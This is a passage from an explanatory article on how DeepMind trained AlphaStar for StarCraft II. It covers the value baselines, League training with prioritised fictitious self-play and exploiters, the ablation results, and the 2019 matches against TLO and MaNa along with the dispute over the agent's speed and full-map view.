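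In a match, AlphaStar's policy alone chooses the actions. Its inputs contain only what its own side can observe, so AlphaStar cannot see through the fog of war. The value function scores those actions during training, and the team did not use it when AlphaStar played people.

Estimating the value from both players' views makes the scores less noisy, because it removes much of the luck that the agent could not have known about. Suppose an agent attacks a base that appears weakly defended, while the opponent has a large army hidden nearby. The value might be 0.2 from the agent's own view and −0.6 from both views. After the loss, the attack scores −1.2 with the first estimate and only −0.4 with the second, since the position was already bad. In another game that looks identical to the agent, there is no hidden army, the value from both views is 0.7 and the attack wins. The scores are then +0.8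 and +0.3.

The extra information does not tilt the policy in any direction when it serves only as the number to subtract. For any number b that does not depend on the chosen action, the average effect of subtracting it is

b · Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = b · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b · ∇ 1 = 0

A value estimate that uses the opponent's observations can serve as a baseline without biasing the policy gradient, because the policy chose its action without them. This reasoning does not cover the value estimates that V-trace and UPGO insert into the return itself. Errors there can mislead the policy, so accuracy matters even more. The policy must still act on its own observations alone. It cannot tell whether an unseen army is waiting, but it can learn how often attacking without knowing succeeds and that scouting first is worthwhile.

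Vinyals and colleagues describe the technique as widely applicable, but it requires access to both sides during training. This is easy to get when a developer's own agents play each other and often impossible with real opponents.

### The total loss

Training minimises one number, the total loss, which is a weighted sum of these terms:

L = w₁ · L(V-trace) + w₂ · L(UPGO) + w₃ · L(TD(λ)) + w₄ · L(KL) + w₅ · L(entropy)

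The first two terms train the policy, the third trains the value function, and the fourth penalizes departures from the supervised policy. The sum includes losses for the pseudo-rewards as well as for winning and losing.

The last term encourages varied choices, as in A3C, by rewarding entropy, −Σ π(a) · log π(a). Entropy is 0.69 for an even choice between two options and 0.06 for a choice of 99% to 1%. The entropy term favours all options equally, including useless ones, whereas the KL penalty favours what people do.

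*TStarBot-X*, the reimplementation of AlphaStar, uses the same kinds of term.

### What each update contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested these components by adding them one at a time and measuring the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents.

| Variant | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| V-trace | 49% |
| + TD(λ) | 73% |
| + UPGO | 82% |

A second experiment changed only the inputs of the value function. The agent won 82% of its games when the value function received the opponent's observations and 22% when it did not.

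In both experiments, the agent played against the first ten Protoss league exploiters, agents the team had trained to find weaknesses in the whole pool of AlphaStar's opponents. Each game's opponent was picked from these ten with equal probability, and none of them learned during the test. The agent was therefore being trained toward a best response, the policy that does best against a given mix of opponents. If the opponents had learned too, they might have caused a difference between two runs, rather than the update rules.

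This design makes the comparison clean but narrow. An agent can score well by exploiting the habits of ten frozen players, so a score of 82% is little evidence of how it would do against people or against opponents that adapt. As in the experiments on human data, the games covered one map and only Protoss against Protoss. The paper also gives a single percentage for each variant, without the spread between repeated runs. The missing spread matters more for the 9 points from UPGO than for the 24 points from TD(λ).

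The 60-point gap for the opponent's observations is the largest and is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that hidden information seriously hindered learning, as well as making the game harder to play. The experiment does not show how the agent failed without these observations. The paper does not report how the supervised policy did against the same ten opponents, so the 22% could mean that reinforcement learning helped a little or that it made the agent worse.

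The *TStarBot-X* team replaced V-trace with a distributed version of PPO, a widely used method that limits how much a single update can change the policy, and kept UPGO. They found little difference between V-trace and PPO within five days of training. V-trace may be one of several workable ways to train the policy on slightly old games, at least at a scale smaller than AlphaStar's.

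## League training: how opponents were chosen

The update rules make an agent better at beating the opponents it meets, so what it learns depends on who they are. For the full training of the Nature version, the team needed opponents that kept getting harder to beat and kept using many different strategies, so it built the League, a growing pool of frozen copies of its agents, and rules for choosing who plays whom.

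### Why self-play goes round in circles

Self-play relies on an assumption that Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, spell out: if each new version of an agent beats the version before it, it also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, where every player v has a rating f(v) and the expected result of a match depends only on the difference:

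φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Here φ(v, w) is positive if v tends to beat w. In such a game, any change that makes an agent better against one opponent makes it better against all of them. In practice, the agent still learns little from a much weaker opponent, because it wins almost every game whatever it does. Self-play avoids this by always matching the agent with an equal opponent.

Rock, paper and scissors cannot be rated so that the higher-rated move always wins. If an agent that always plays rock repeatedly trains against its latest copy, it learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, even though each version beats the one before. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, a player's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others.

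In StarCraft II, an agent with much better control of its units beats a clumsy one with almost any plan. Between equally skilled agents, though, rushing beats expanding, expanding beats defending, and defending beats rushing. An agent that trains against its current copy can therefore improve against that copy while losing the ability to beat an older one, which DeepMind calls forgetting.

### Fictitious self-play

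Fictitious self-play keeps an agent's past versions as opponents and trains the agent towards a best response to all of them, with each version equally likely to be chosen for a game.

In rock-paper-scissors, the pool might start with one player who always chooses rock. The best response is paper. Once a paper player joins, paper is still best, since it beats rock and ties with itself. With two paper players in the pool, scissors does as well as paper. Once a scissors player joins, scissors is the best choice until there are enough scissors players to make rock better. The newest player still cycles through rock, paper and scissors, but the pool as a whole approaches one third of each.

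Vinyals and colleagues note that in any two-player zero-sum game, the mixture of agents in fictitious self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. A player who follows it has no weakness to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each move at random with equal odds, which breaks even on average against anybody. The latest agent alone can still be easy to beat, because the result applies only to the mixture. But a neural network can vary its strategy from game to game, so a single agent can in principle play like the whole mixture. The January version instead used several agents, drawn from the Nash mixture of an earlier league, against the professionals.

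DeepMind found that fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents in StarCraft II. The pool of opponents fills up with old players that the agent beats nearly every time, and a game against one of them takes as much computing as any other game.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Prioritised fictitious self-play, or PFSP, keeps the pool but chooses the useful opponents more often. If A is the learning agent and C runs over all the candidates in the pool, the probability of choosing the frozen player B is

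P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

The function f turns A's win rate x against a player into a weight, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The default weighting is (1 − x)^p, which is large for opponents that usually beat A and zero for opponents that never do. A larger exponent p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. The alternative weighting, x(1 − x), is largest for opponents as strong as A.

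Suppose the pool has three players, which A beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64. These add up to 0.90, so the player that A finds hardest to beat gets 0.64 / 0.90, or 71%, of the games.

| A's win rate against the player | Fictitious self-play | PFSP with (1 − x)² | PFSP with x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
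| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

When the opponents might be so strong that the learner hardly ever wins, Vinyals and colleagues weight each opponent by x(1 − x), where x is the learner's probability of beating that opponent. An agent that loses every game gets as little information from the results as one that wins every game.

Under fictitious self-play, the agent maximises its average win rate over the pool. With the default weighting, (1 − x)^p, it comes closer to maximising its win rate against the opponent it does worst against. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation to max–min optimisation, and prefer it because a player with an excellent average can still be easy to exploit.

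Researchers still use PFSP for the same reasons. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents it as the way to avoid wasting games on weak opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to drones that chase a moving target.

Balduzzi and colleagues had argued against training players on their weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, training rock against paper, which beats it, makes it more like scissors. If every player in a pool trains this way, they become more alike. Their own algorithm instead trains each strong player against the opponents it already beats or ties. In two games where players divide a fixed budget among several contests, it produced stronger populations than self-play, fictitious play or training against the Nash mixture.

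The objection has less force for an agent that has to face every opponent alone. In one example from Balduzzi and colleagues, the players are points on a disc, and the point at the centre ties with all the others. An agent that drifts to the centre becomes the one player nobody can exploit, which is roughly the aim for AlphaStar. But a League made up only of such agents would soon run out of varied opponents, so AlphaStar gets its variety from human data and from agents with a different role.

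### Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters

The League has three kinds of learner, all starting from a network trained to imitate human players. DeepMind compares the exploiters to a friend who helps a StarCraft player practise by exposing the flaws in that player's game, and who does not need to beat everyone else.

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
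| Purpose | To beat everyone | To find weaknesses in the main agents | To find weaknesses in the whole League |
| Learners per race | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Opponents | 35% self-play, 50% PFSP against all past players, 15% special cases | Main agents, current or past | PFSP against all past players |
| A frozen copy joins the League | Every 2 × 10⁹ steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ steps | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 × 10⁹ steps |
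| Reset to the imitating network | Never | After every copy | With a probability of 25% after each copy |

At the usual 50,000 steps a second, 2 × 10⁹ steps take about 11 hours.

Self-play here means games between the three current main agents, so the Protoss agent also meets the current Terran and Zerg agents. Another 15% of a main agent's games are reserved for past main agents that it used to beat and no longer can, and for past main exploiters that still beat it. If there are no such opponents, those games go to self-play. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of these rules, checks the exploiters first. A comment in the code suggests that they are used when the main agent wins fewer than 30% of its games against any one of them. If the current opponent in self-play is too strong, the code substitutes an older copy of it, chosen with the x(1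 − x) weighting.

**Main exploiters.** A new main exploiter can only imitate people, so late in training it would lose almost every game against a current main agent. It therefore plays past copies of the main agents half of the time, and whenever its chance of beating the current one is below 20%. The x(1 − x) weighting favors copies close to its own level, so it faces stronger opponents as it improves. Otherwise, it plays the current main agents.

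**League exploiters** use PFSP against the whole pool to find a strategy that no player in it can counter. Main exploiters do not target league exploiters, whose strategies can therefore have glaring weaknesses.

Resetting an exploiter erases everything it has learned, except for the frozen copy in the League. Exploiters are reset because they would otherwise tend to refine the attack they already had. After a reset, an exploiter starts again from the network trained to imitate human players, which has a broad range of strategies, and may find a different attack.

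A central coordinator maintains a table of estimated win rates between all players, uses it to choose each match, and resets the exploiters. Extra machines play additional games to keep the estimates up to date.

### One weakness, from discovery to repair

Players often wall off the entrance to their base with buildings, leaving a small gap for their own units to get out. Small, fast enemy units can run through the gap and kill the workers. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, TLO showed a game in which AlphaStar plugged such a gap with a single unit. Vinyals credited this to reinforcement learning in general and "especially" to the exploiters, since an exploiter would probably sneak through any imperfect wall.

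The League's rules show how such a repair would come about. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Discovery.** A main exploiter that has just restarted tries various human openings. Running small units through the gap wins more often than its other plans, so the actor-critic updates make that attack more common. The exploiter first beats older copies of the main agent and then the current one.
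2. **Freezing.** The exploiter either beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games or reaches its time limit. A frozen copy joins the League, and the exploiter goes back to the imitating network.
3. **Pressure.** The main agent now meets this attack in training for the first time, and it wins only 25% of the games. Suppose the League has 300 other players and the main agent beats each of them 95% of the time. With the squared weighting, the exploiter's copy gets 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 300 × 0.0025), or 43%, of the PFSP games. These are half of the main agent's games. If the copy is also the only special case, it gets the 15% share as well, so it takes up more than a third of the agent's training.
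4. **Repair.** In some of these games a unit happens to stand in the gap, and the main agent wins more of them. The updates make that placement more likely.
5. **Memory.** Once the main agent wins 95% of the games against the copy, the copy gets only about one game in 600. It stays in the pool, however, and its share rises again if the main agent ever stops plugging the gap.

If fictitious self-play had supplied half of the games, as PFSP does here, the copy would have appeared in one game in 600 from the start. Repairing the wall would also have raised the agent's average win rate over the pool by only about 0.2 percentage points, so training to maximize that average would hardly have rewarded the repair.

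Vinyals's explanation, given in an interview, is plausible, but the Nature paper does not track this weakness during training. Human players also plug gaps with single units, so AlphaStar may have learned part of the habit by imitating them.

### The scale of the training

The League had 12 learners, four for each race. Each used 32 of Google's third-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, for 44 days. Half of these devices chose actions in the games, and the other half updated the network. The total comes to

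12 learners × 32 TPUs × 44 days × 24 hours = 405,504 TPU-hours

Each learner had 16,000 games running at once, or 192,000 across the League. The games ran on ordinary processors, using about 4,200 cores per learner and some 50,000 in total. By the end, the League had created almost 900 players. These figures leave out the ablations and any earlier attempts.

In the Rock Paper Shotgun interview, Vinyals estimated that AlphaStar had played the equivalent of roughly 200 years, which DeepMind had given as the maximum for each agent of the January version. The Nature paper's figures suggest more. Its agents waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations, so the 50,000 steps that a learner processed each second correspond to about five hours of play. At that rate, a learner would get through about 2,200 years of play in 44 days, or 1,100 if each sequence, which it processed twice, is counted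 once.

David Silver, one of the project's two leaders, told the same interviewer that an academic institution could probably match the results if it used its resources effectively. That would have been hard with this training method, because a laboratory with eight such TPUs would need almost six years to repeat the run once.

### What each part of the League contributed

Vinyals and colleagues ran two sets of ablations on the League. In one, they compared ways of choosing opponents when all the learners are main agents, and measured the final agent's Elo rating and its forgetting. To measure forgetting, the team regularly took the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged these figures over the training run.

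| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play almost matched the mixture of self-play and PFSP on Elo. The mixture's 21-point lead means winning 51% or 52% of games, and a second training run might have reversed it. The two methods differed much more in forgetting. At a typical moment in training, a self-play agent would lose more than half of its games against some earlier version of itself. Adding PFSP removed most of this weakness without making the agent weaker overall.

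Agents trained with PFSP and no self-play remained good at beating earlier players, but they improved slowly and finished 246 points behind agents trained with self-play. This is probably because the pool contained only past copies, so the learner had no opponent as good as itself. PFSP still finished 130 points ahead of fictitious self-play.

The other set of ablations added the exploiters. It rated the main agents by Elo and also compared the leagues as wholes, using a measure from Balduzzi and colleagues called relative population performance. Each league sends a mixture of its players, chosen so that the other side can exploit it as little as possible. If P is the table of win rates between the players of league A and those of league B, and p and q are the two mixtures, the score of league A is

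RPP = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ · Pᵢⱼ · qⱼ

Suppose leagues A and B have two players each. A's first player wins 90% of its games against B's first player and 20% against B's second. A's second player wins 30% against B's first and 60% against B's second. League A does best by sending its first player 30% of the time, which wins it 48% of games whichever player B sends. A score of 50% would mean the two leagues are equal.

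| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| + Main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| + League exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Together the exploiters added 284 Elo points to the main agents. The Nature paper's formula converts this to a 67% win rate against agents trained without exploiters, while the approximation printed beside it gives 76%. The gain in relative population performance is larger, as expected, because a league with exploiters contains more kinds of player.

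The Elo gain may be somewhat inflated because 20 of the 57 test opponents were league exploiters from the full training run. Agents that had trained against exploiters had already practised against similar opponents, unlike agents trained without them. The other test opponents, 20 early main agents and 17 agents with fixed human strategies, do not introduce this bias.

Like the experiments on human data, these were limited to one map, Protoss against Protoss, and 10¹⁰ steps, about a twentieth of what a learner processed in the full run. A longer run might widen the gaps, because an agent trained by self-play would have more time to cycle through the same strategies, or it might narrow them if the main agents eventually found the same weaknesses without help. The paper rates each agent from 11,000 games, so luck in single games has little effect on the ratings, but it doesn't report how much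 results vary between repeated training runs.

### Cycles inside the League

After the full run, Vinyals and colleagues had all the players in the League play each other and recorded the win rate for every pair in a payoff matrix. They searched the matrix for cycles of three players in which each beats the next at least 70% of the time. They found around 3,000,000 cycles that include at least one exploiter and around 200 among main agents alone.

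The raw counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because most of the players were exploiters. If each main agent was copied every 11 or 12 hours, about 270 of the 900 players would be main agents. They could form about 3.2 million trios, compared with 118 million trios that include an exploiter. About one in 16,000 of the trios made up only of main agents would then be cycles, compared with one in 40 of the trios with an exploiter, so cycles would still be about 400 times as common when an exploiter was included.

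Newer main agents consistently beat older ones and the exploiters. At each point in training, the Nash mixture of all players in the League put most of its weight on recent players. One main agent copy, for instance, entered the mixture when it joined on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players had made it obsolete. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that training did not cycle through the same strategies.

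This is good evidence that PFSP worked as intended, since the main agents trained to beat all earlier agents and largely succeeded. It is weaker evidence about StarCraft II itself, which may have strong strategies that form cycles and that no agent in the League discovered.

The main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, but the exploiters' resets and limited training time may also explain it. Each main exploiter started from the same network, trained by imitation, and had at most 4 × 10⁹ steps, about 22 hours, before it started over. The main agents never reset, so each new exploiter started further behind them. The exploiters' later failures show that weaknesses had become hard to find within a day, but a longer search might still have found some.

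The team also tested the main agents against the 17 agents with fixed human strategies. It had held these agents out of the League and trained them without exploiters. One used a cannon rush, an attack with defensive towers built next to the enemy base. The share of these strategies that the main agents beat rose steadily during training. (The graph's caption reverses the two sides, but its axis label and the paper's main text agree on this.) A strategy counted as beaten if the main agent won more than half of 160 games, so the main agent could lose 45% of its games to a cannon rush and still count as beating it.

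### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers a theory of why a population of opponents helps. Czarnecki had also worked on AlphaStar. The paper proposes that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone, and wide in the middle because many mediocre styles beat each other in cycles.

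The paper proves that the middle of the top, where strategies beat one another in cycles, is extremely wide. For any table of who beats whom, however cyclic, it constructs strategies that follow the table. Each strategy opens by signalling its own number to the opponent through harmless moves, and both players then look up their match in the table and win or lose accordingly. A game with room for n such yes-or-no signals therefore contains a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues put n at 36,000 or more for ten minutes of StarCraft, assuming 60 signals a second. At StarCraft II's 22.4 updates a second, n is about 13,000, which still gives an enormous cycle. The paper acknowledges that nobody would play these strategies, but their existence means an agent can't be trained to deal with every cycle in the game one by one.

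The theory is more useful on how large a population needs to be. Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into clusters. The first contains the strategies in the game's Nash mixture, the second contains those in the Nash mixture of the remaining strategies, and so on. They prove that if a training pool contains one complete cluster, any new agent that beats every agent in the pool must belong to a better cluster, so training cannot go in circles. The League's exploiters can be seen as an attempt to fill in the current cluster, so that a main agent cannot beat the pool just by switching styles.

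The theory also offers a reason for starting from human data. An agent that begins at a high skill level, where the spinning top is narrower, has fewer styles to cover, so a smaller pool of opponents is enough.

To test the idea, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players of different strengths for each of several small games, including Connect Four and Go on tiny boards. They then ran a simple learning rule that replaces the oldest player in a population with one that beats the population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies, but above a certain size almost all populations converged on the strongest ones. In the disc game, which has no skill dimension, no population size stopped the cycling.

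"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" used the payoff matrix of AlphaStar's League for StarCraft II, and it also had the shape of a spinning top. The paper warns that this shape comes from AlphaStar's training and is not necessarily that of StarCraft II itself. For example, the early agents at the narrow bottom of the top look as if they were trying to lose, but only because the League trained every later agent to beat them. The paper's theorem also guarantees nothing for AlphaStar in practice, because StarCraft II is too large for anyone to check whether 900 players contain a complete cluster.

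### From internal tests to human opponents

Every player in the League started from a network trained on the same human games. These players and the 17 held-out opponents all used the same network design and interface. Beating the held-out opponents shows that the main agents had not specialised narrowly in the League's own players. However, people may try things that no agent in this family would, and they can study an opponent and adapt to it between games.

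Later experiments in other games support the use of learned exploiters. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained agents to share a resource fairly, then measured how much a newly trained free-rider could take from them. Lower scores are better, and an unprotected group of six scores 6. Agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51, while those trained against one fixed greedy opponent scored between 1.90 and 2.24.

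An agent can be more robust than others and still be easy to beat. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents in a two-player fighting game by freezing each one and training a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. The league-trained agent was among the more robust, yet the opponent trained against it won 94% of the games. Human players also found simple plans that beat the trained agents fairly consistently, such as defending and landing well-timed low kicks. AlphaStar's main exploiters are the same kind of test, but with a time limit. The Nature paper reports no run in which an exploiter trained against the frozen final agents until it stopped improving.

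Agents that rank low within a league can still be the strongest against outside opponents. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) used five recipes to train agents for Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. One recipe included some fixed outside opponents in training. Its agents were the hardest to beat for all four outsiders in the test (a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models), but they came 17.7th out of 20 on average against the other trained agents. The game is much simpler than StarCraft II, and there were only ten training runs, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But AlphaStar's League had no outsiders in its training pool. Its internal Elo ratings can show which version is better at beating AlphaStar agents, but they are weaker evidence of which would do better against people.

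MaNa had lost to the January version of AlphaStar. In DeepMind's October 2019 announcement of the Nature version, which the League had trained, he called the games compelling and added that, as a professional, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

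## The matches against TLO and MaNa, and the dispute over speed and view

MaNa first played AlphaStar on 19 December 2018 and lost all five games to the January version, which had beaten his team-mate TLO by the same score a week earlier. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on the ladder map Catalyst LE, in version 4.6.2 of StarCraft II. The dispute is about how the January version won, since it could see and act in ways that no person can. DeepMind tightened the limits for the Nature version partly to answer its critics.

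### Ten games in December

TLO plays Zerg professionally but played Protoss, his second race, against AlphaStar. DeepMind rated his Protoss at Grandmaster level. He placed himself in the top 1 percent of Protoss players but below professional level, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss*. MaNa was a harder test, as a Protoss specialist whom DeepMind counted among the ten strongest in the world.

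The agents had first learned to imitate human games and then trained against each other for 14 days, with 16 TPUs per agent. In this early league, new agents branched off from existing ones, and frozen copies of the existing agents stayed in the pool as opponents. Each agent had its own learning objective instead of one of the three roles used later. One might train to beat a single rival, and another to beat a range of rivals while building more of a particular unit. In the first days the agents favoured risky rushes with Photon Cannons, which are defensive towers, or Dark Templars, which are invisible soldiers. Later agents replaced these with other strategies, such as building more workers than usual or sacrificing two Oracles, a type of aircraft, to disrupt the opponent's economy.

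The AlphaStar agents that played MaNa had trained for a week longer than those that played TLO. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2019) used DeepMind's chart of the league to work out how much the agents improved in that week. MaNa's opponents won 94% of their training games against TLO's, which corresponds to a lead of about 880 MMR points in Blizzard's rating model.

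DeepMind drew the agents from the league's Nash mixture without replacement, so every game brought a new opponent. In an ordinary series, a professional who loses the first game has seen some of the opponent's habits and can prepare for them in the second. That knowledge helped much less against the January version, because the next agent had its own strategy. COGconnected's *A Well-Trained AI Took on StarCraft II Pros* reports that TLO had watched footage of AlphaStar beforehand and felt "extremely confident", but he could not read an opponent that changed its plan each time. Even if a player noticed a serious weakness in one agent, he had no second game against it in which to exploit that weakness.

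AlphaStar won all five games of its series against MaNa, but five games are a small sample. If the two had been equal, AlphaStar would have won all five one time in 32. With a 55% chance of winning each game, it would have done so about one time in 20. The series is good evidence that MaNa was the weaker side under these conditions, but little evidence of how much weaker.

DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019. According to Irpan (2019), MaNa later said on his livestream that staff had asked him and TLO to cover their team shirts with DeepMind hoodies. The January show consisted mostly of recordings, which included all of AlphaStar's wins, and Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* teased DeepMind about this.

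In the recordings, AlphaStar consistently kept building workers even when this delayed its first extra base, and it made many Stalkers, which can jump a short distance with an ability called Blink. Human players knew both ideas. Stalkers normally lose to Immortals, a sturdier Protoss unit and the standard counter to them. In the fourth game against MaNa, however, AlphaStar moved its Stalkers in and out of range so well that they gradually destroyed all his Immortals. Irpan admired its judgement about when to advance and retreat, but wrote that it was hard to see how MaNa had a chance against such control.

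### The game AlphaStar lost

In the live game on 24 January, MaNa played a prototype that had to move a camera around the map. It could see details and act only within its current screen. It had trained for seven days. MaNa found that the agent managed its units badly when he harassed it, and he won.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the agent's loss to MaNa. The camera may have made the game too complicated for the agent, which seemed less likely to split its army than its predecessors and less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map. The agent may have needed more training, since the agents that played TLO had also trained for about a week and were far weaker than those that first played MaNa. Or all the agents may have had similar flaws, and MaNa needed six games to find one. Korzekwa favours the first two explanations but cannot rule out the third.

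Short training time may not explain the camera agent's loss to MaNa. The agents that played TLO had also trained for only a week, in a league that was itself a week old. The camera agent trained against the existing league, so it had strong opponents from the start, and DeepMind's chart shows it passing 7,000 MMR on the internal leaderboard within seven days. Either the agent had trained enough, or ratings from games between agents don't reflect the kind of weakness that MaNa found. An agent learns to defend only against tactics that other agents in its league use, and harassment like MaNa's may have been missing from the league.

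### DeepMind's case

DeepMind wrote that the December matches took place "without any game restrictions". It attributed the victories to better decisions and ruled out click rate, reaction time and the raw interface as the cause. It had four pieces of evidence:

- **Speed.** AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, MaNa 390 and TLO 678.
- **Reactions.** On average, 350 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action.
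- **Attention.** The agents switched their activity from one context to another about 30 times a minute, similar to the two professionals, although they had no camera to move.
- **Interface.** DeepMind trained two further agents against the league, one with the raw interface and one with a camera. The camera agent was almost as strong, and both finished above DeepMind's estimates for TLO and MaNa.

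The phrase about restrictions is accurate for the game itself, whereas OpenAI's Dota 2 program had lost to professionals in 2018 on a cut-down version of its game. But TLO and MaNa had to play on one map and with one of the six possible pairings of races. A columnist at The Escapist compared the event to a tennis match in which Serena Williams has to wear skis and play five children at once, but still thought it impressive that the children won.

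On 29 January, five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a clarification to its speed chart. It mentioned TLO's rapid-fire hot-keys and a key binding that added to his figure by moving units between control groups (selections of units saved under a key). It also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. This acknowledgement undercuts much of the first argument, because a few seconds often decide a fight in StarCraft II.

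### Speed in battle

DeepMind had capped the January version's speed. Irpan, citing the company's question-and-answer session on Reddit, gives the limits as 600 APM over any 5 seconds (50 actions), 400 over 15 seconds (100 actions) and 300 over 60 seconds (300 actions). The agent could therefore take 50 actions in each of two consecutive five-second periods of fighting, then pause for five seconds, and stay within the first two limits. Professionals had advised on the caps, which were meant to allow for human bursts as well as averages.

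Viewers nevertheless saw the game's counter reach 900 or even 1,500 APM. This may be partly because of how StarCraft II counts actions. An order with a target, such as an attack, counts as two actions. Selecting units or giving an order without a target counts as one, and moving the camera isn't counted. If DeepMind's limit applied to whole orders, 50 targeted orders in five seconds would show as 1,200 APM, or 1,800 if each also registered a new selection.

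Korzekwa went through the replays to see what the players were doing at their fastest. In the second game against MaNa, his software measured an average of 180 APM and a five-second peak of 495 for AlphaStar, compared with 270 and 615 for MaNa. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak near the end, in the battle that probably decided the game. It was moving units individually, concentrating fire on the most vulnerable enemies, lifting others off the ground with a special ability and sending units after MaNa's workers.

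To see how much pointless actions can inflate a player's actions per minute (APM), Korzekwa played a game against the built-in opponent with as many of them as he could manage. His average rose from 50 APM to 130, and he played about as well as before.

He then examined 15 tournament games between professionals, chosen to include players known for speed, and separated peaks in combat from those outside it. Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat, their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350. Some were higher, but he could not confidently identify any above 400 to 450 after excluding empty clicks and orders to production buildings. One winner never exceeded 215 in the fights measured. In a 600 APM burst by Serral, a top Zerg player, about a third of the actions were repeated orders to transform units, which a player can give by holding down a key.

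AlphaStar needed to peak at nearly 500 actions per minute (APM) in combat in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa found 14 cases in which it averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat, and six in which it stayed above 500 APM for more than five seconds. It also made no stray clicks. He concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thinks this is harder to prove than many critics assumed.

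He lists several limits to his evidence. He is not an expert player, he decided by eye which moments counted as combat, and his software placed events a few seconds off, which matters with five-second windows. The software also seems to count fewer actions than DeepMind's figures do, so his numbers should be compared only with each other. Still, the gap between about 450 for the fastest human fights and over 500 for AlphaStar's understates the difference, because AlphaStar gave exact orders by specifying a unit directly, while a person has to click on a moving unit with a mouse.

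Aleksi Pietikäinen argued in an essay, which Boing Boing quoted, that DeepMind had set the caps on the agent's actions too high because of the human data. People click far more than they need to, and an agent trained to imitate them learns to do the same. Under a strict limit, it would waste much of its allowance on needless clicks. Pietikäinen argued that DeepMind therefore had to loosen the limit, and that the agent then learned through reinforcement learning to put the spare actions to better use in battle. Pietikäinen found it "deeply unsatisfying" that team members still described the agent's mechanical limits as human-like.

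The theory is plausible, but nobody outside DeepMind could test it on the January version, and later evidence is ambiguous. Vinyals and colleagues had the imitation-only agent from the Nature version play against itself under different speed limits, and the limit they chose did not weaken it. This suggests that copied clicks were not a handicap by then. But the new limit exempts duplicate actions, and many empty clicks are duplicates, so the limit avoids the problem Pietikäinen described.

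Irpan thought the complaints were partly fair but partly overlooked what had changed. Bots had been playing with thousands of actions per minute (APM) for years without coming near professional level, so speed alone could not have beaten MaNa. Before December it was an open question whether any program could beat a professional even without speed limits. Irpan thought people were angry because DeepMind had implied a fair contest by saying that AlphaStar stayed within human limits, and they then watched it do things no human could. Spectators might have objected less to a program that openly used thousands of APM throughout.

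He compares the response to AlphaStar with the response to OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 program whose 250-millisecond reaction time was within human range. When one player chose a character that jumps into range and attacks by surprise, the program immediately disabled it every time. A program whose average speed or speed limit is within human range can still act with a consistency that people never achieve.

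Playing fast also depends on deciding quickly. In a fight, a player has to choose each order before giving it, and thinking time may limit a professional as much as mouse speed does. If so, AlphaStar's bursts of actions partly reflect quick decisions, which is closer to what DeepMind claimed. The replays can't show how much of the speed came from quick decisions and how much from fast execution.

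### Seeing the whole map

The January version used the raw interface, so it could see everything outside the fog of war without moving a camera. Korzekwa thinks this advantage was probably significant. The agent did not have to look around, and it could more easily control several groups far apart, which it did very effectively against MaNa. At one point, AlphaStar had three groups of Stalkers attacking and withdrawing around his army at the same time.

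The raw interface also weakened units that rely on hiding. A person sees a cloaked unit, such as a Dark Templar, only as a faint shimmer that is easy to miss in a busy moment. According to Irpan, the January version received the unit's type and position directly. When MaNa sent Dark Templars towards it, the agent began making Observers, which reveal cloaked units, as soon as the Dark Templars came into its range. A precise list of hit points also helps an agent assign just enough attackers to each target.

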